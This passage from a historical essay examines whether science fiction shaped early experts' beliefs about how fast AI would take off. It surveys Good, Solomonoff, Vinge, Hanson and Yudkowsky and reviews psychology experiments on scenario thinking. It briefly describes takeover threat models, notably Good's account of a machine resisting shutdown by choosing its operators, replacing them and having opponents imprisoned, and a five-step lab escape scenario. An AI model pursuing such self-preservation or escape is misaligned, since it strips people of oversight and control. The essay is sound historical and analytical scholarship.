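Good leaves the fourth step unstated, and Chalmers supplies it by describing generations of machines that each create more intelligent machines. The third step is a little hasty because Good compares the machine with the cleverest individual. A large team would presumably have designed the machine, and one machine might not be able to improve on the team's work.

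No step in the argument specifies how long anything takes. Five redesigns would take ten weeks at two weeks each, or twenty years at four years each. The argument works equally well in both cases, and humans end up far behind in both. The only hint of speed is the word "explosion", which appears only in the conclusion. The argument supports a hard takeoff only with an added premise about how quickly each machine produces a better one.

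The British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, it seemed fairly probable that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. If that is right, the gap between human ability and ultraintelligence is small, and whoever could pay for the first machine might soon be able to pay for the second. Good doesn't explain why doubling the budget would be enough, and he offers no story in place of an explanation.

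### The machine that refused

Good mentions science fiction immediately after the argument. He says the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, and finds it curious that "this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction". He adds that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. A little later, he predicts that people will fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even love them, and calls these remarks "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction".

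This is the best evidence the early papers offer the critics. Good knew science fiction about superhuman machines, thought its writers had seen something that most scientists had missed, and said so in print. But "this point" must refer to the claim that the machine would be the last necessary invention, the condition that it be docile, or perhaps the whole idea of an explosion. None of these concerns how long the explosion would last.

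Good describes only one fictional plot, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good gives neither title nor author, and none of the more than one hundred entries in the paper's reference list is a work of fiction. Because the intelligence explosion never starts in this story, Good treats it as an objection and replies that the machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. Both the story and the word "gradually" are a poor fit for an argument that takeoff would be sudden.

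Good introduces the intelligence explosion in a sentence that cites three of his own works: the 1951 review, the 1959 lecture and the 1962 essay (references 22, 34 and 44). These citations show that he was developing the idea by 1951, too early for *Colossus* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* to have been its source. He may have read earlier fiction. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" had described machines designing better minds in 1932, but the papers don't indicate whether Good knew the story. Turing is at least as plausible a source, since he and Good had talked about thinking machines during the war.

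Good also influenced fiction. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Stanley Kubrick consulted Good about computing and AI for the film of *2001*. Clarke's novel of the same name credits Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky with showing how neural networks could be generated automatically. The scientific debate therefore had some influence on the story's computer, HAL 9000, which Wilks calls the most famous artificial superintelligence in science fiction.

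Good believed in an intelligence explosion, but his picture of how machines would gain power was not especially sudden. In a 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes at length, Good explains why people couldn't simply switch the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, suggest that they be well paid, and select older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed, and if necessary have them imprisoned or executed. This process sounds as if it would take years.

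### A few months, or eight years

In November 1970, *Life* magazine printed a prediction much more specific than anything in Turing or Good. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. The machine would then educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

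This is a hard takeoff by any of the usual definitions, but Minsky later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him, so it is poor evidence of what he believed. It does show that in 1970 a mass-market magazine attributed a takeoff lasting months to a leading scientist and presented it as a forecast. Novelists who later wrote about self-improving computers could draw on a nonfiction source.

Even if the quotation is accurate, it includes no reason for the estimate of months, so the estimate can't be traced to a story or any other source. Minsky's biography doesn't settle the question either. He advised Kubrick on *2001* and later wrote an afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*, so he was exposed to plenty of science fiction but also helped shape it.

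Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, did give reasons. In "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence" (1985), he considered what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. They would join the research community and help improve computers. As computers improved, the same budget would buy more machine researchers, who would improve computers faster still.

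A simplified version of the mathematics shows where the speed comes from. Let C be the research capacity of the whole community, humans and machines together, and C₀ its value at the start. Suppose that the community's percentage growth rate is proportional to C, so that a community twice as capable improves itself twice as fast. Then

dC/dt = kC²,

where k is a constant, and the solution is

C(t) = C₀ / (1 − kC₀t).

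The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kC₀), and capacity becomes infinite. Solomonoff called this the "infinity point". Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes four years, the infinity point comes after eight years. At year seven, capacity is eight times its starting value. Under exponential growth with the same first doubling time, it would be about 3.4 times.

Solomonoff took the result to mean that the equations stop being valid near the infinity point, not that anything would become infinite. The predicted speed depends on the assumption that the growth rate keeps rising in proportion to capacity. This assumption may well be false, but a reader can dispute it without referring to any novel.

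The timetable is also less abrupt than the one in *Life*, and only this one comes with a worked-out mechanism. Capacity takes four years to double, long enough for people to notice, and most of the growth comes at the very end.

### A check against Muehlhauser's timeline

A search through scientific papers might miss what fiction contributed. The timeline by lukeprog (Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute) provides a partial check, because he listed novels and papers together and tried to credit each idea to its first appearance. Four of its thirteen dated entries lead with a work of fiction: *R.U.R.*, "With Folded Hands", *Colossus* and *The Adolescence of P-1*.

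Muehlhauser readily credits novelists with other ideas in the timeline, but he traces the ideas about speed to scientists. He credits Turing's 1951 lecture with the idea that machine takeover could quickly follow machine intelligence, and Good's 1959 lecture with the intelligence explosion.

Muehlhauser describes the timeline as incomplete. It has no entry for the *Life* quotation or for Solomonoff's article. It mentions Campbell's 1932 story only as a cross-reference under Butler's letter, although the story is about machines designing better minds and is arguably a closer precursor of the intelligence explosion than von Neumann's lectures. Muehlhauser quotes Turing on machines taking control, but with an ellipsis in place of the words about *Erewhon*, so a reader looking for fiction's influence would miss the only place in these papers where a scientist names a novel in describing a machine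 takeover.

None of these papers relies on a story when stating how fast AI would advance, though one would expect at least one to do so if fiction had given the early theorists their belief in a fast takeoff. Turing's use of *Erewhon* fits the weaker hypothesis that fiction supplied examples, and the references to critical sizes suggest a common source in physics. Good is the hardest case, because he openly admired science fiction and could have found the idea of machines designing better machines there before 1951. But he expected a quick change because he thought weak machines would be useless and strong ones would cost only twice as much as human-level ones. Both reasons look like an engineer's guesses, and the only plot he mentions supports neither.

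## Vernor Vinge and the words hard takeoff and soft takeoff

If fiction shaped expert beliefs about takeoff speed, it most likely did so through Vernor Vinge. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he published his first story in 1965 and taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he left to concentrate on writing. He said several times how fast he expected takeoff to be, and he often named the stories he had in mind.

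Vinge's forecast made his own stories harder to write almost from the start. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes a 2001 recollection in which he traces the term to a 1982 scientific panel, where it occurred to him that once a machine matched human intelligence, "very soon things would be very different". He published the idea in January 1983 as a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine. He thought it already troubled science fiction writers, who could no longer make realistic guesses about an interstellar future, and that they needed a nuclear war in between to set a story more than a century ahead in an intelligible world.

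### Argument and illustration in the 1993 essay

Vinge made the case at length in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, mainly because computer hardware was improving steadily. The hardware trend doesn't show how fast things would move afterwards, and Vinge gives two reasons for his view on that.

One reason is a comparison with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to test each change on living creatures. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argues that machines running such simulations much faster still would open a gap as large as the one between humans and animals. The other reason is close to Good's argument, which Vinge quotes, but Vinge adds a claim about time that Good left out, that smarter machines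 would create still smarter ones "on a still-shorter time scale".

Neither reason implies a particular speedup, and Vinge doesn't pick one. If machines did research a thousand times faster than people, ten years of work would take about 88 hours. At ten times faster, it would take a year. These figures assume that every part of research speeds up equally, including making chips and waiting for experiments to finish. Vinge himself had doubts about how much speed alone would achieve. He called a merely faster human mind "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thoughts, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

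Immediately after his argument, Vinge writes that the change will throw away all the old rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Two sentences later he turns to fiction, adding in parentheses that Greg Bear has imagined the main changes taking place "in a matter of hours". He means "Blood Music", the story of the intelligent cells. Vinge later asks what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the singularity arrives, and admits that he has only analogies to offer.

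This is closer to what the critics would predict than anything in Turing or Good. Vinge's reasoning supports only "much more rapid", and the only work he cites for an actual duration is Bear's short story. But no step of the argument depends on the story, and cutting the parenthesis that mentions it would remove little besides the word "hours". Vinge's own two figures are also longer than Bear's, and one is about thirty times the other, which suggests he was guessing with no way to estimate the answer. Bear's story may still have made a change within hours seem conceivable to him.

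Vinge didn't firmly separate fiction from forecasting. To show how awareness of the coming upheaval spread between the 1960s and the 1980s, he cites his own *Omni* piece and three works of fiction, including "Blood Music". He thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology could do, were perhaps the first to feel the effects. He treated a careful story as a kind of forecast, and a critic could fairly object to that.

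Vinge also made the claim without a story. When Kelly (1995) asked him what the singularity meant, in the *Wired* interview *Singular Visionary*, Vinge said that after human-level machines it was "only a small leap" to imagine smarter ones "soon thereafter", but he gave no duration.

### Hanson's challenge on timing

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that people in the 1990s argued a great deal about the singularity but rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea, and 13 did. Good, Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec were invited but did not comment. At least three of the commenters (Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick) wrote science fiction. Vinge replied to all 13, and on September 6, 1998 the discussion moved to the Extropians mailing list, a forum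 for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, disputed the assumption that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks of the first superhuman intelligence. He argued that a superintelligence would still need money, equipment and the cooperation of slow-moving people and companies. More called the singularity "a wonderful plot device" but doubted that it described the likely future. This was an early, polite version of the criticism that the idea belongs to fiction.

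Vinge answered that he expected the transition to be "superfast" and referred More to the comparison with evolution. He added that a soft takeoff would be much safer and that he hoped for one, so he was at least not predicting the speed he wanted. In his reply to Brin, he said he suspected that he had entered the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". He was admitting bias, though he didn't attribute it to any story.

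On September 7, Hanson told the list that the central issue was now timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might achieve almost anything in a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that something similar would happen within a few years. Hanson said Vinge had shown himself to be reasonable by admitting that a slower transition was possible, but that this did not "substitute for an analysis in favor of his radical claim".

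Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up, and he saw two problems with this. For about a hundred thousand years, until a century ago, progress sped up enormously even though human brains ran no faster. Over the past century, computer processors became vastly faster, but the rate of progress hardly rose.

The programmer Hal Finney suggested that computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking to have made a difference. Hanson replied that even if they came to supply most of it and kept improving at the current rate, growth might reach a doubling every two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough to count as Vinge's scenario.

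Vinge's next contribution was a classification. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on September 16, divides the possible futures into three: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognize), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. After warning that betting was "really foolish now", Vinge ranked more specific outcomes from most to least probable:

1. A "very hard takeoff" from fine-grained distributed systems, meaning huge numbers of small processors working together over networks.
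2. No singularity, because programmers never learn to manage very complex software.
3. Intelligence amplification, in which people use technology to enhance their own minds, tied with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea that humans and machines are merging into one global organism.

He expected Metaman to bring a very "gentle" takeoff. Amplification might be slow to develop and explosive once it happened.

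The message contains no probabilities or durations and no answer to Hanson's two objections. Hanson gave up the same day, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed but was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. This was a little harsh, because Vinge had warned that his university work might make him slow or brief, and Hanson (1998) had told the list so beforehand in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*.

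Still, the exchange shows that Vinge had an argument that progress would speed up, but none that it would speed up enough for a very hard takeoff. The critics' hypothesis is that a fictional plot took the place of that missing argument. In 1998, however, he pointed to computing, explaining that since 1993 the development of distributed systems had "impressed me a lot". He cited no published story in support of the speed.

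Vinge did invent one story, in a reply to the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, about two nations that are each convinced the first to build a superintelligence will win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the arms race is down to its "final hours" and both sides take enormous risks. Vinge called it "a grim little story" and thought it might describe a real extinction. He uses it to show why a hard takeoff would be dangerous, but he assumes the speed without arguing for it.

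### Where the two terms came from

The terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" are older than the message of September 16, where later writers often start their history. Vinge used both terms in his replies to the commenters, which were online by September 2. In them, he calls a slow transition a "soft takeoff", attributes a soft-takeoff scenario to Moravec, and warns against "a hard take-off during an arms race".

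Even this wasn't the first use. Hanson's original comment, which Vinge was answering, already has "soft take-off" in quotation marks, along with the phrase "about a century". Much of that comment consists of Vinge's own phrases, so Hanson was probably quoting him here too, perhaps from an interview or a talk. Neither term appears in the 1995 *Wired* interview or in the 1993 essay's discussion of speed. Vinge most likely began using both terms between 1995 and the summer of 1998, in conversation about the real future, although someone on the mailing list could have used them before him.

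The economist W. W. Rostow had already used the metaphor of "take-off" in the 1950s for the point at which a country's growth becomes self-sustaining. Nothing connects the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" to a story.

The terms spread quickly among people who took the singularity seriously. In a comment on Brad Templeton's *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, objected that Templeton had assumed a transition slow enough for people to follow. In a "hard takeoff", Atkins wrote, people might look back and identify "the period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". The decimal point is presumably a joke, but the comment shows that by 2004 at least one insider associated the term with a few days.

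Hanson and Yudkowsky used "Hard Takeoff" as a chapter title in their 2008 debate. The Alignment Forum's *AI takeoff* still uses both terms and lists Vinge among those who thought a soft takeoff would be better than a hard one.

Vinge's two terms probably influenced how people thought about takeoff speed, because they encouraged people to sort a continuous range of durations into two categories. They may have made hard takeoff easier to discuss, but if so, they did the same for soft takeoff.

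### What Yudkowsky read on page 47

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the clearest testimony that a science fiction book changed an expert's life. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a message he sent to the Extropians list on September 7, describes how he grew up hoping to upload his mind and walk through the worlds of his favorite science fiction and fantasy. Then he borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from the library. The second paragraph on page 47 predicts a singularity in human history, a point at which "extrapolation breaks down" and people need new models. Yudkowsky first thought that Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

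If this passage is spoken by a character or sums up a plot, then fiction turned the teenage Yudkowsky into the best-known advocate of a hard takeoff. But if Vinge was speaking in his own voice, Yudkowsky was responding to a nonfiction claim that happened to be printed between two stories.

It is almost certainly Vinge's own voice. The book is *True Names ... and Other Dangers*, a 1987 collection in which each story has a short introduction (Author Wars, *True Names ... and Other Dangers*). The first story is "Bookworm, Run!" and the second is "True Names" (Worlds Without End, *True Names ...and Other Dangers*). "Bookworm, Run!" is 14,000 words long (Vinge, 1993, *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge*). At 300 to 400 words to a paperback page, it would fill 35 to 47 pages, so page 47 should be near the end of that story and the start of the introduction to "True Names".

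The wording is stronger evidence, because Vinge's 1983 *Omni* piece contains almost the same sentence, including "When this happens, human history will have reached a kind of singularity". *Omni* printed it as opinion, and Vinge evidently reused it in the commentary for his collection.

Vinge also makes no claim about takeoff speed in that sentence. He predicts that the world will pass beyond human understanding, which could happen over a weekend or over fifty years. Yudkowsky's testimony shows that Vinge's commentary led him to his vocation, but not that his belief in a hard takeoff came from it or from the stories on either side of it. He made his case for a fast takeoff a few months later in "Staring into the Singularity", his 1996 article about shrinking doubling times.

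Fiction still helped the idea reach readers. A publisher printed the commentary because Vinge had stories to sell, and a library shelved it where a young science fiction reader would find it. Other people met the idea in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). The *Whole Earth Review* version of the 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), opens with a note by the issue's guest editor, whom the idea had haunted since he read the novel. Finney told the Extropians list that he had learned of it from the same book.

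Neither of them would have learned much about takeoff speed from *Marooned in Realtime*, because its characters are in suspended animation when the singularity happens and wake to find Earth empty. Finney noticed that the clues in the novel point to people gradually linking their minds into a single superhuman group, not to AI.

Yudkowsky agreed, and his reply is a rare case of an expert comparing a story's pace with his own forecast. He wrote that enhancing human intelligence has "a relatively long takeoff time" because people first have to improve the technology and then use it to improve themselves. He called this "Great for _stories_". An AI that rewrites itself has only one step to repeat, so a novelist who includes one needs some device to hold it back. In real life he expected the AI, and therefore a faster takeoff than the one that suited fiction.

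### Borrowed words

Yudkowsky did take words from Vinge's novels. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the superintelligences are called "Powers" and live in a region called the Transcend. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky also calls superintelligences Powers, and he uses "Transcend Point" for the moment when each gain in an AI's intelligence lets it improve itself enough to produce another gain at least as large.

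Yudkowsky argued that an AI reprogramming itself can make only small improvements until it understands its own design, so progress stalls. Once it understands the design, it can add new abilities or build a better AI. He therefore predicted a bottleneck followed by "a sharp snap upwards", which would start below human level and quickly pass it. He admitted that More could be right and that an AI might get stuck at about human level, perhaps for as long as ten years.

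Yudkowsky uses novels in this document mainly as labels. He lists reasons why superintelligences might leave humans alone, and several entries end with the title of a book that depicts the result. He says he doesn't see how superintelligence could be confined to the edge of the galaxy, as it is in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, outside science fiction. This is what one would expect if fiction supplied examples and words while the belief came from elsewhere.

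Yudkowsky did no better than Vinge at deriving a duration. In another message that September, he put the singularity "somewhere between one hour and one year" after the first AI with superhuman scientific ability, a range whose upper end is nearly nine thousand times its lower end.

### The 2005 slides

Vinge gave his most precise definitions in slides for a September 2005 conference, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005). A soft takeoff takes years, and people may not agree on when it began or ended. A hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and gives no obvious warning. Vinge cites two nonfiction books for soft takeoff, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Moravec's *Robot*, along with one novel, Stross's *Accelerando*. He cites only "Blood Music" for hard takeoff.

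Vinge's choice of reference gives critics a strong example. He probably named the hard takeoff, and when he needed a reference for it, he cited Bear again, twelve years after first citing him. He had a nonfiction source available, because he had read and answered Yudkowsky's comments in 1998.

But Vinge mostly cited fiction. Another slide in the same talk lists possible paths to the singularity with ten citations, eight of them to fiction, including four to his own stories. For fine-grained distributed systems, his favorite path in 1998, he cited a Schroeder novel and one of his own novellas. A lone story beside "hard takeoff" is therefore unremarkable, and the two nonfiction books beside "soft takeoff" are the exception. Kurzweil and Moravec had written books he could recommend, whereas the case for a hard takeoff was mostly on web pages and mailing lists. The slide with the takeoff terms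 also refers to reasons for thinking a hard takeoff plausible and even likely, so he didn't mean Bear's story to be the only support for it.

The figure of 100 hours doesn't come directly from "Blood Music" either, since the changes in Bear's story take weeks inside one man before they speed up. Vinge had been giving similar durations for years, sometimes citing Bear and sometimes not. In April 2005, in *Talk for USENIX'05*, he said a hard takeoff would take "only a few days (or a few hours!)" and cited nothing for it. He never published a calculation for any of these numbers. He probably meant "100 hours" as a vivid way of saying "too fast to respond to".

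Vinge also thought hard takeoffs were poor material for the kind of story he wanted to write. He told the April audience that a fun story about characters "slipping beyond human ken" was nearly impossible, and that many writers brought up the singularity only to explain why they could keep it partly offstage. His forecast certainly influenced science fiction. Locus, the genre's trade magazine, calls the 1993 essay "hugely influential among SF writers".

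His own novels follow the same pattern. The characters in *Marooned in Realtime* miss the event. *A Deepness in the Sky* is set thousands of years into a future where software stopped improving and the singularity never came, the outcome he ranked second in 1998. *A Fire Upon the Deep* shows a hard takeoff, but only at the beginning, and most of the plot is set where the laws of nature make another one impossible. The novels therefore show very little of the scenario he considered most likely.

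## Interviews and experiments on whether fiction changes expectations

Essays and mailing-list posts record only what their authors chose to write about fiction. Researchers have also asked AI experts how stories have affected them, and have given people stories and measured whether their expectations changed, but they have rarely asked about takeoff speed.

### What AI researchers read

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard, in *What AI researchers read*, interviewed twenty working AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading. They called it a pilot study and combined the interviews with earlier evidence. They found six areas in which literature plays a role, and Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, gives examples of each:

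- **Research focus.** William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made one team think about a cooler interface, although it didn't give them their research ideas.
- **Career choice.** Isaac Asimov's robot stories were a key reason one researcher wanted to become an expert in cognitive robotics.
- **Community.** A major UK research centre named two common areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a signal to read them.
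- **Communication.** Researchers mention films such as *The Terminator* to the public, sometimes only to explain how little their work resembles them.
- **Ethics.** One researcher used Andrei Tarkovsky's films to think about minds, and another credited *Madame Bovary* with sharpening an ethical self-awareness.
- **Future societies.** Researchers named Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy as models of where their work might lead.

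None of the six is about how fast AI will advance. The last comes closest, but the Culture novels take place long after machines have surpassed people, and Robinson's trilogy follows the settlement of Mars over nearly two centuries. A reader could learn a good deal about living with advanced technology from either, but almost nothing about takeoff. Vinge's *True Names* also comes up, but as an influence on virtual reality research.

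Dillon says that popular stories about AI sometimes influence the researchers themselves, but doesn't give an example involving a forecast. Dillon also thinks that claims of direct influence are often apocryphal. For instance, people credit Arthur C. Clarke's fiction with inventing the communications satellite, but he proposed it in a 1945 letter to a magazine. A better example is Marvin Minsky, who spent six months with scientists at a national laboratory trying unsuccessfully to design a space elevator like the one in Clarke's fiction. So a story can get an AI expert to work on something, but talking to twenty people about their favorite books was unlikely to show whether a story can change an expert's estimate of how long something will take.

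For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars of AI and its future from computing, literature, education and other fields. The scholars thought popular stories about AI went to extremes. Hopeful stories promised too much or treated AI as magic, while frightening ones showed it taking over as a superintelligence or threatening people's livelihoods. All of the scholars found these extremes unhelpful, and they mostly blamed the media, science fiction writers and big technology companies.

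But Chubb and colleagues had asked about the stories that shape public discussion, so the scholars were mostly describing how fiction affects other people. Someone who thinks films mislead the public may well be right without ever having considered whether the same films misled them too.

### Imagining an outcome

Experiments avoid this problem because participants don't have to know what influenced them. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did. Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic* that the students knew the scenario was hypothetical.

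Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can picture it. Some of the students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference, so picturing it was apparently enough.

In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's season record did not differ. The length of a takeoff is a quantity, more like a season record than an invitation. Imagining a sudden takeover might make people more willing to say that one could happen without changing their estimates of how many months a takeoff would last. One null result with 93 students is weak evidence for this, but it is a reason not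 to assume that a vivid story changes every kind of forecast.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983 that even professionals can judge a detailed scenario more likely than one of its parts. They questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, and asked 245 Canadian undergraduates similar questions. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause. The table gives the average (geometric mean) probability that each group assigned to the event happening in 1983.

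| Outcome | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | With the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

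The higher figures in the last column can't be right if the lower ones are. Any year with both an invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations is also a year with a suspension of relations, so the combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone. Yet the forecasters who read about the invasion gave an average probability more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that a plausible cause makes a better story, and that people judge probability partly by how coherent the story is.

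To see how far this could mislead someone about AI, take a hypothetical story of sudden takeover that needs five things to happen:

1. A laboratory automates its own research.
2. The automated researchers find large improvements.
3. The improvements arrive within weeks.
4. Nobody outside the laboratory notices.
5. The resulting system escapes control.

If each of the story's five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step likely may wrongly conclude that the whole story is likely too. At 90% per step the chance is 59%, and at 70% it is 17%.

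In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky used the Istanbul result to warn about futurists who tell detailed histories of the future and audiences who accept those histories in full. The warning applies equally to detailed stories of soft and hard takeoffs.

It also doesn't follow that sudden takeovers are less likely than people think. The 33% is the chance of one particular story, and other routes may lead to the same result. Tversky and Kahneman noted that thinking in scenarios makes people underestimate the chance of outcomes that can come about in many individually unlikely ways. If there were ten independent routes to a sudden takeover, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 40%, even though any single story about it would seem unlikely.

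Experts have some protection, because they often break a forecast into parts. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When other students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, only 31% made the mistake.

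### Getting absorbed in a story

The scenarios in these experiments were only a sentence or two long. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, gave people a full story, "Murder in the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient kills a young girl. They were studying "transportation", their term for being absorbed in a story. OnFiction (2014) describes their questionnaire, which has 11 general items, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", and four about mental images from the particular story.

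In Green and Brock's first experiment, with 97 participants, the more absorbed readers held more beliefs that fit the story, for example about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. In the second, with 69 participants, absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in the story. These results could just mean that people get more absorbed in stories they already agree with, but in a later experiment, Green and Brock used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those people ended up with fewer beliefs that fit the story.

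Beliefs generally shifted about as much when Green and Brock labeled the story as fiction as when they labeled it as fact. This gives some support to critics of the hard takeoff, since knowing that *The Terminator* is made up may not stop it from influencing a viewer's beliefs. But it also makes fiction less distinctive as an influence. The University of Cambridge's *The Problem of Evidence (2)* argues that the persuasive story need not be fiction, so a gripping magazine article about the singularity might have had the same effect.

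In a review of later research, Green and Appel (2024) write that the experience of a story changes people "at least temporarily". But for the critics to be right, the stories people read as teenagers must still affect the forecasts they make as professionals.

### Fictional evidence and good-story bias

None of this shows whether stories make people expect a faster or slower takeoff. Two ideas from the AI debate are relevant, and they can support opposite answers.

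Yudkowsky used the term "generalization from fictional evidence" for the mistake of treating a story as an example of something that had happened. He argued that people who bring up *The Terminator* don't think it is true, but reason from it much as they would from a historical case. For example, they might infer that a real computer would start a nuclear war because the film's computer did. The story also sets the starting point for the discussion. Someone who begins with *The Matrix* will ask who would win a war between humans and machines, and may never ask what other kinds of artificial mind people could build.

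Yudkowsky once caught himself arguing from a novel's plot. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone cited a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that Vinge didn't expect links between brains and computers to raise intelligence much. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realized that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. This is better testimony than his account of reading Vinge in the library, because it shows an expert using a novel's plot to reason about a question relevant to takeoff. But the incident is small, since he already had a view, took only a bad argument about it from the plot, and noticed his mistake.

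The political scientist Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that experts, like ordinary citizens, turn to fiction when thinking about AI because history has so few examples of a new technology threatening to end the world. If he is right, it is surprising that people don't mention *The Terminator* more often.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) suggests that good-story bias would arise if films, television and novels made some futures feel more familiar than others. He asks when the reader last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. He writes that this scenario may be much more probable than one in which heroes fight off robot warriors, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch", so hardly anyone films it. He advises anyone who thinks the bias is real to give more credence to boring possibilities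 and less to dramatic ones. He cites no experiment in which films had this effect, and calls the evidence on biases in judging risk ambiguous.

In Yudkowsky's account, the direction of the error depends on the story, because people's thinking stays close to the first example they encounter. Someone who starts from Clarke's telephone network will expect takeoff to happen too quickly, and someone who starts from *Accelerando* will expect it to take too long. In Bostrom's account, the error is always in the same direction, because storytellers consistently avoid endings in which nobody foresees or resists the takeover, and audiences will therefore underrate that outcome.

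The *Terminator* films show how the two can conflict. Suppose a viewer's own reasoning points to a takeoff of ten years, and the films pull that estimate a quarter of the way toward their own timing on a logarithmic scale. The estimate falls to about three years if the viewer remembers Skynet's 25 days of learning, but rises to about 13 years if the viewer remembers the three decades of war. The war isn't a takeoff, but people may not distinguish them when they recall a film.

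Yudkowsky agreed with Bostrom about films. He used the same example, complaining that *The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies and a long struggle when they should be thinking of a superintelligence that wins at once. Both writers thought popular fiction made people underestimate how suddenly AI could take over, while the critics say it made experts overestimate this.

Good-story bias mainly concerns whether humans get to fight back, and only indirectly how long a machine takes to improve. A viewer could learn from *The Terminator* both that machines become superintelligent in weeks and that humans will have decades to resist them. That viewer would expect a hard takeoff but still underestimate the chance of sudden extinction.

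### Experiments about AI

No published experiment appears to have assigned people stories about AI and then measured how long they expected a takeoff to last. The most similar experiments measured other opinions.

In Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe surveying a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. They also asked which science fiction films and shows people had seen. Half the respondents got this question before the ones about weapons and half got it afterwards, to test whether a reminder of such stories changed their answers. The survey also tested the effect of calling the weapons "killer robots". Neither the reminder nor the phrase had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

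People who had seen a lot of science fiction, however, were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased their opposition. Carpenter and Young conclude that these stories affect only people deeply immersed in them. This gives the critics some support, because the small group who wrote about takeoff in the 1990s were much more like the heavy viewers than like the general public. It is still fairly weak evidence, because heavy viewers may differ in other ways and an effect found only in a small subgroup is more likely to be a fluke.

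More recently, *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested imagined scenarios on other subjects. In its two preregistered experiments, people wrote personal scenarios about policy risks with the help of an AI, one experiment covering satellites and the other science funding. The scenarios made the risks feel closer than an expert-written vignette did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, and closer than writing about something unrelated did, by 0.80 and 0.90. The differences between these figures suggest that the expert's vignette made the risks feel roughly half a standard deviation closer than unrelated writing did.

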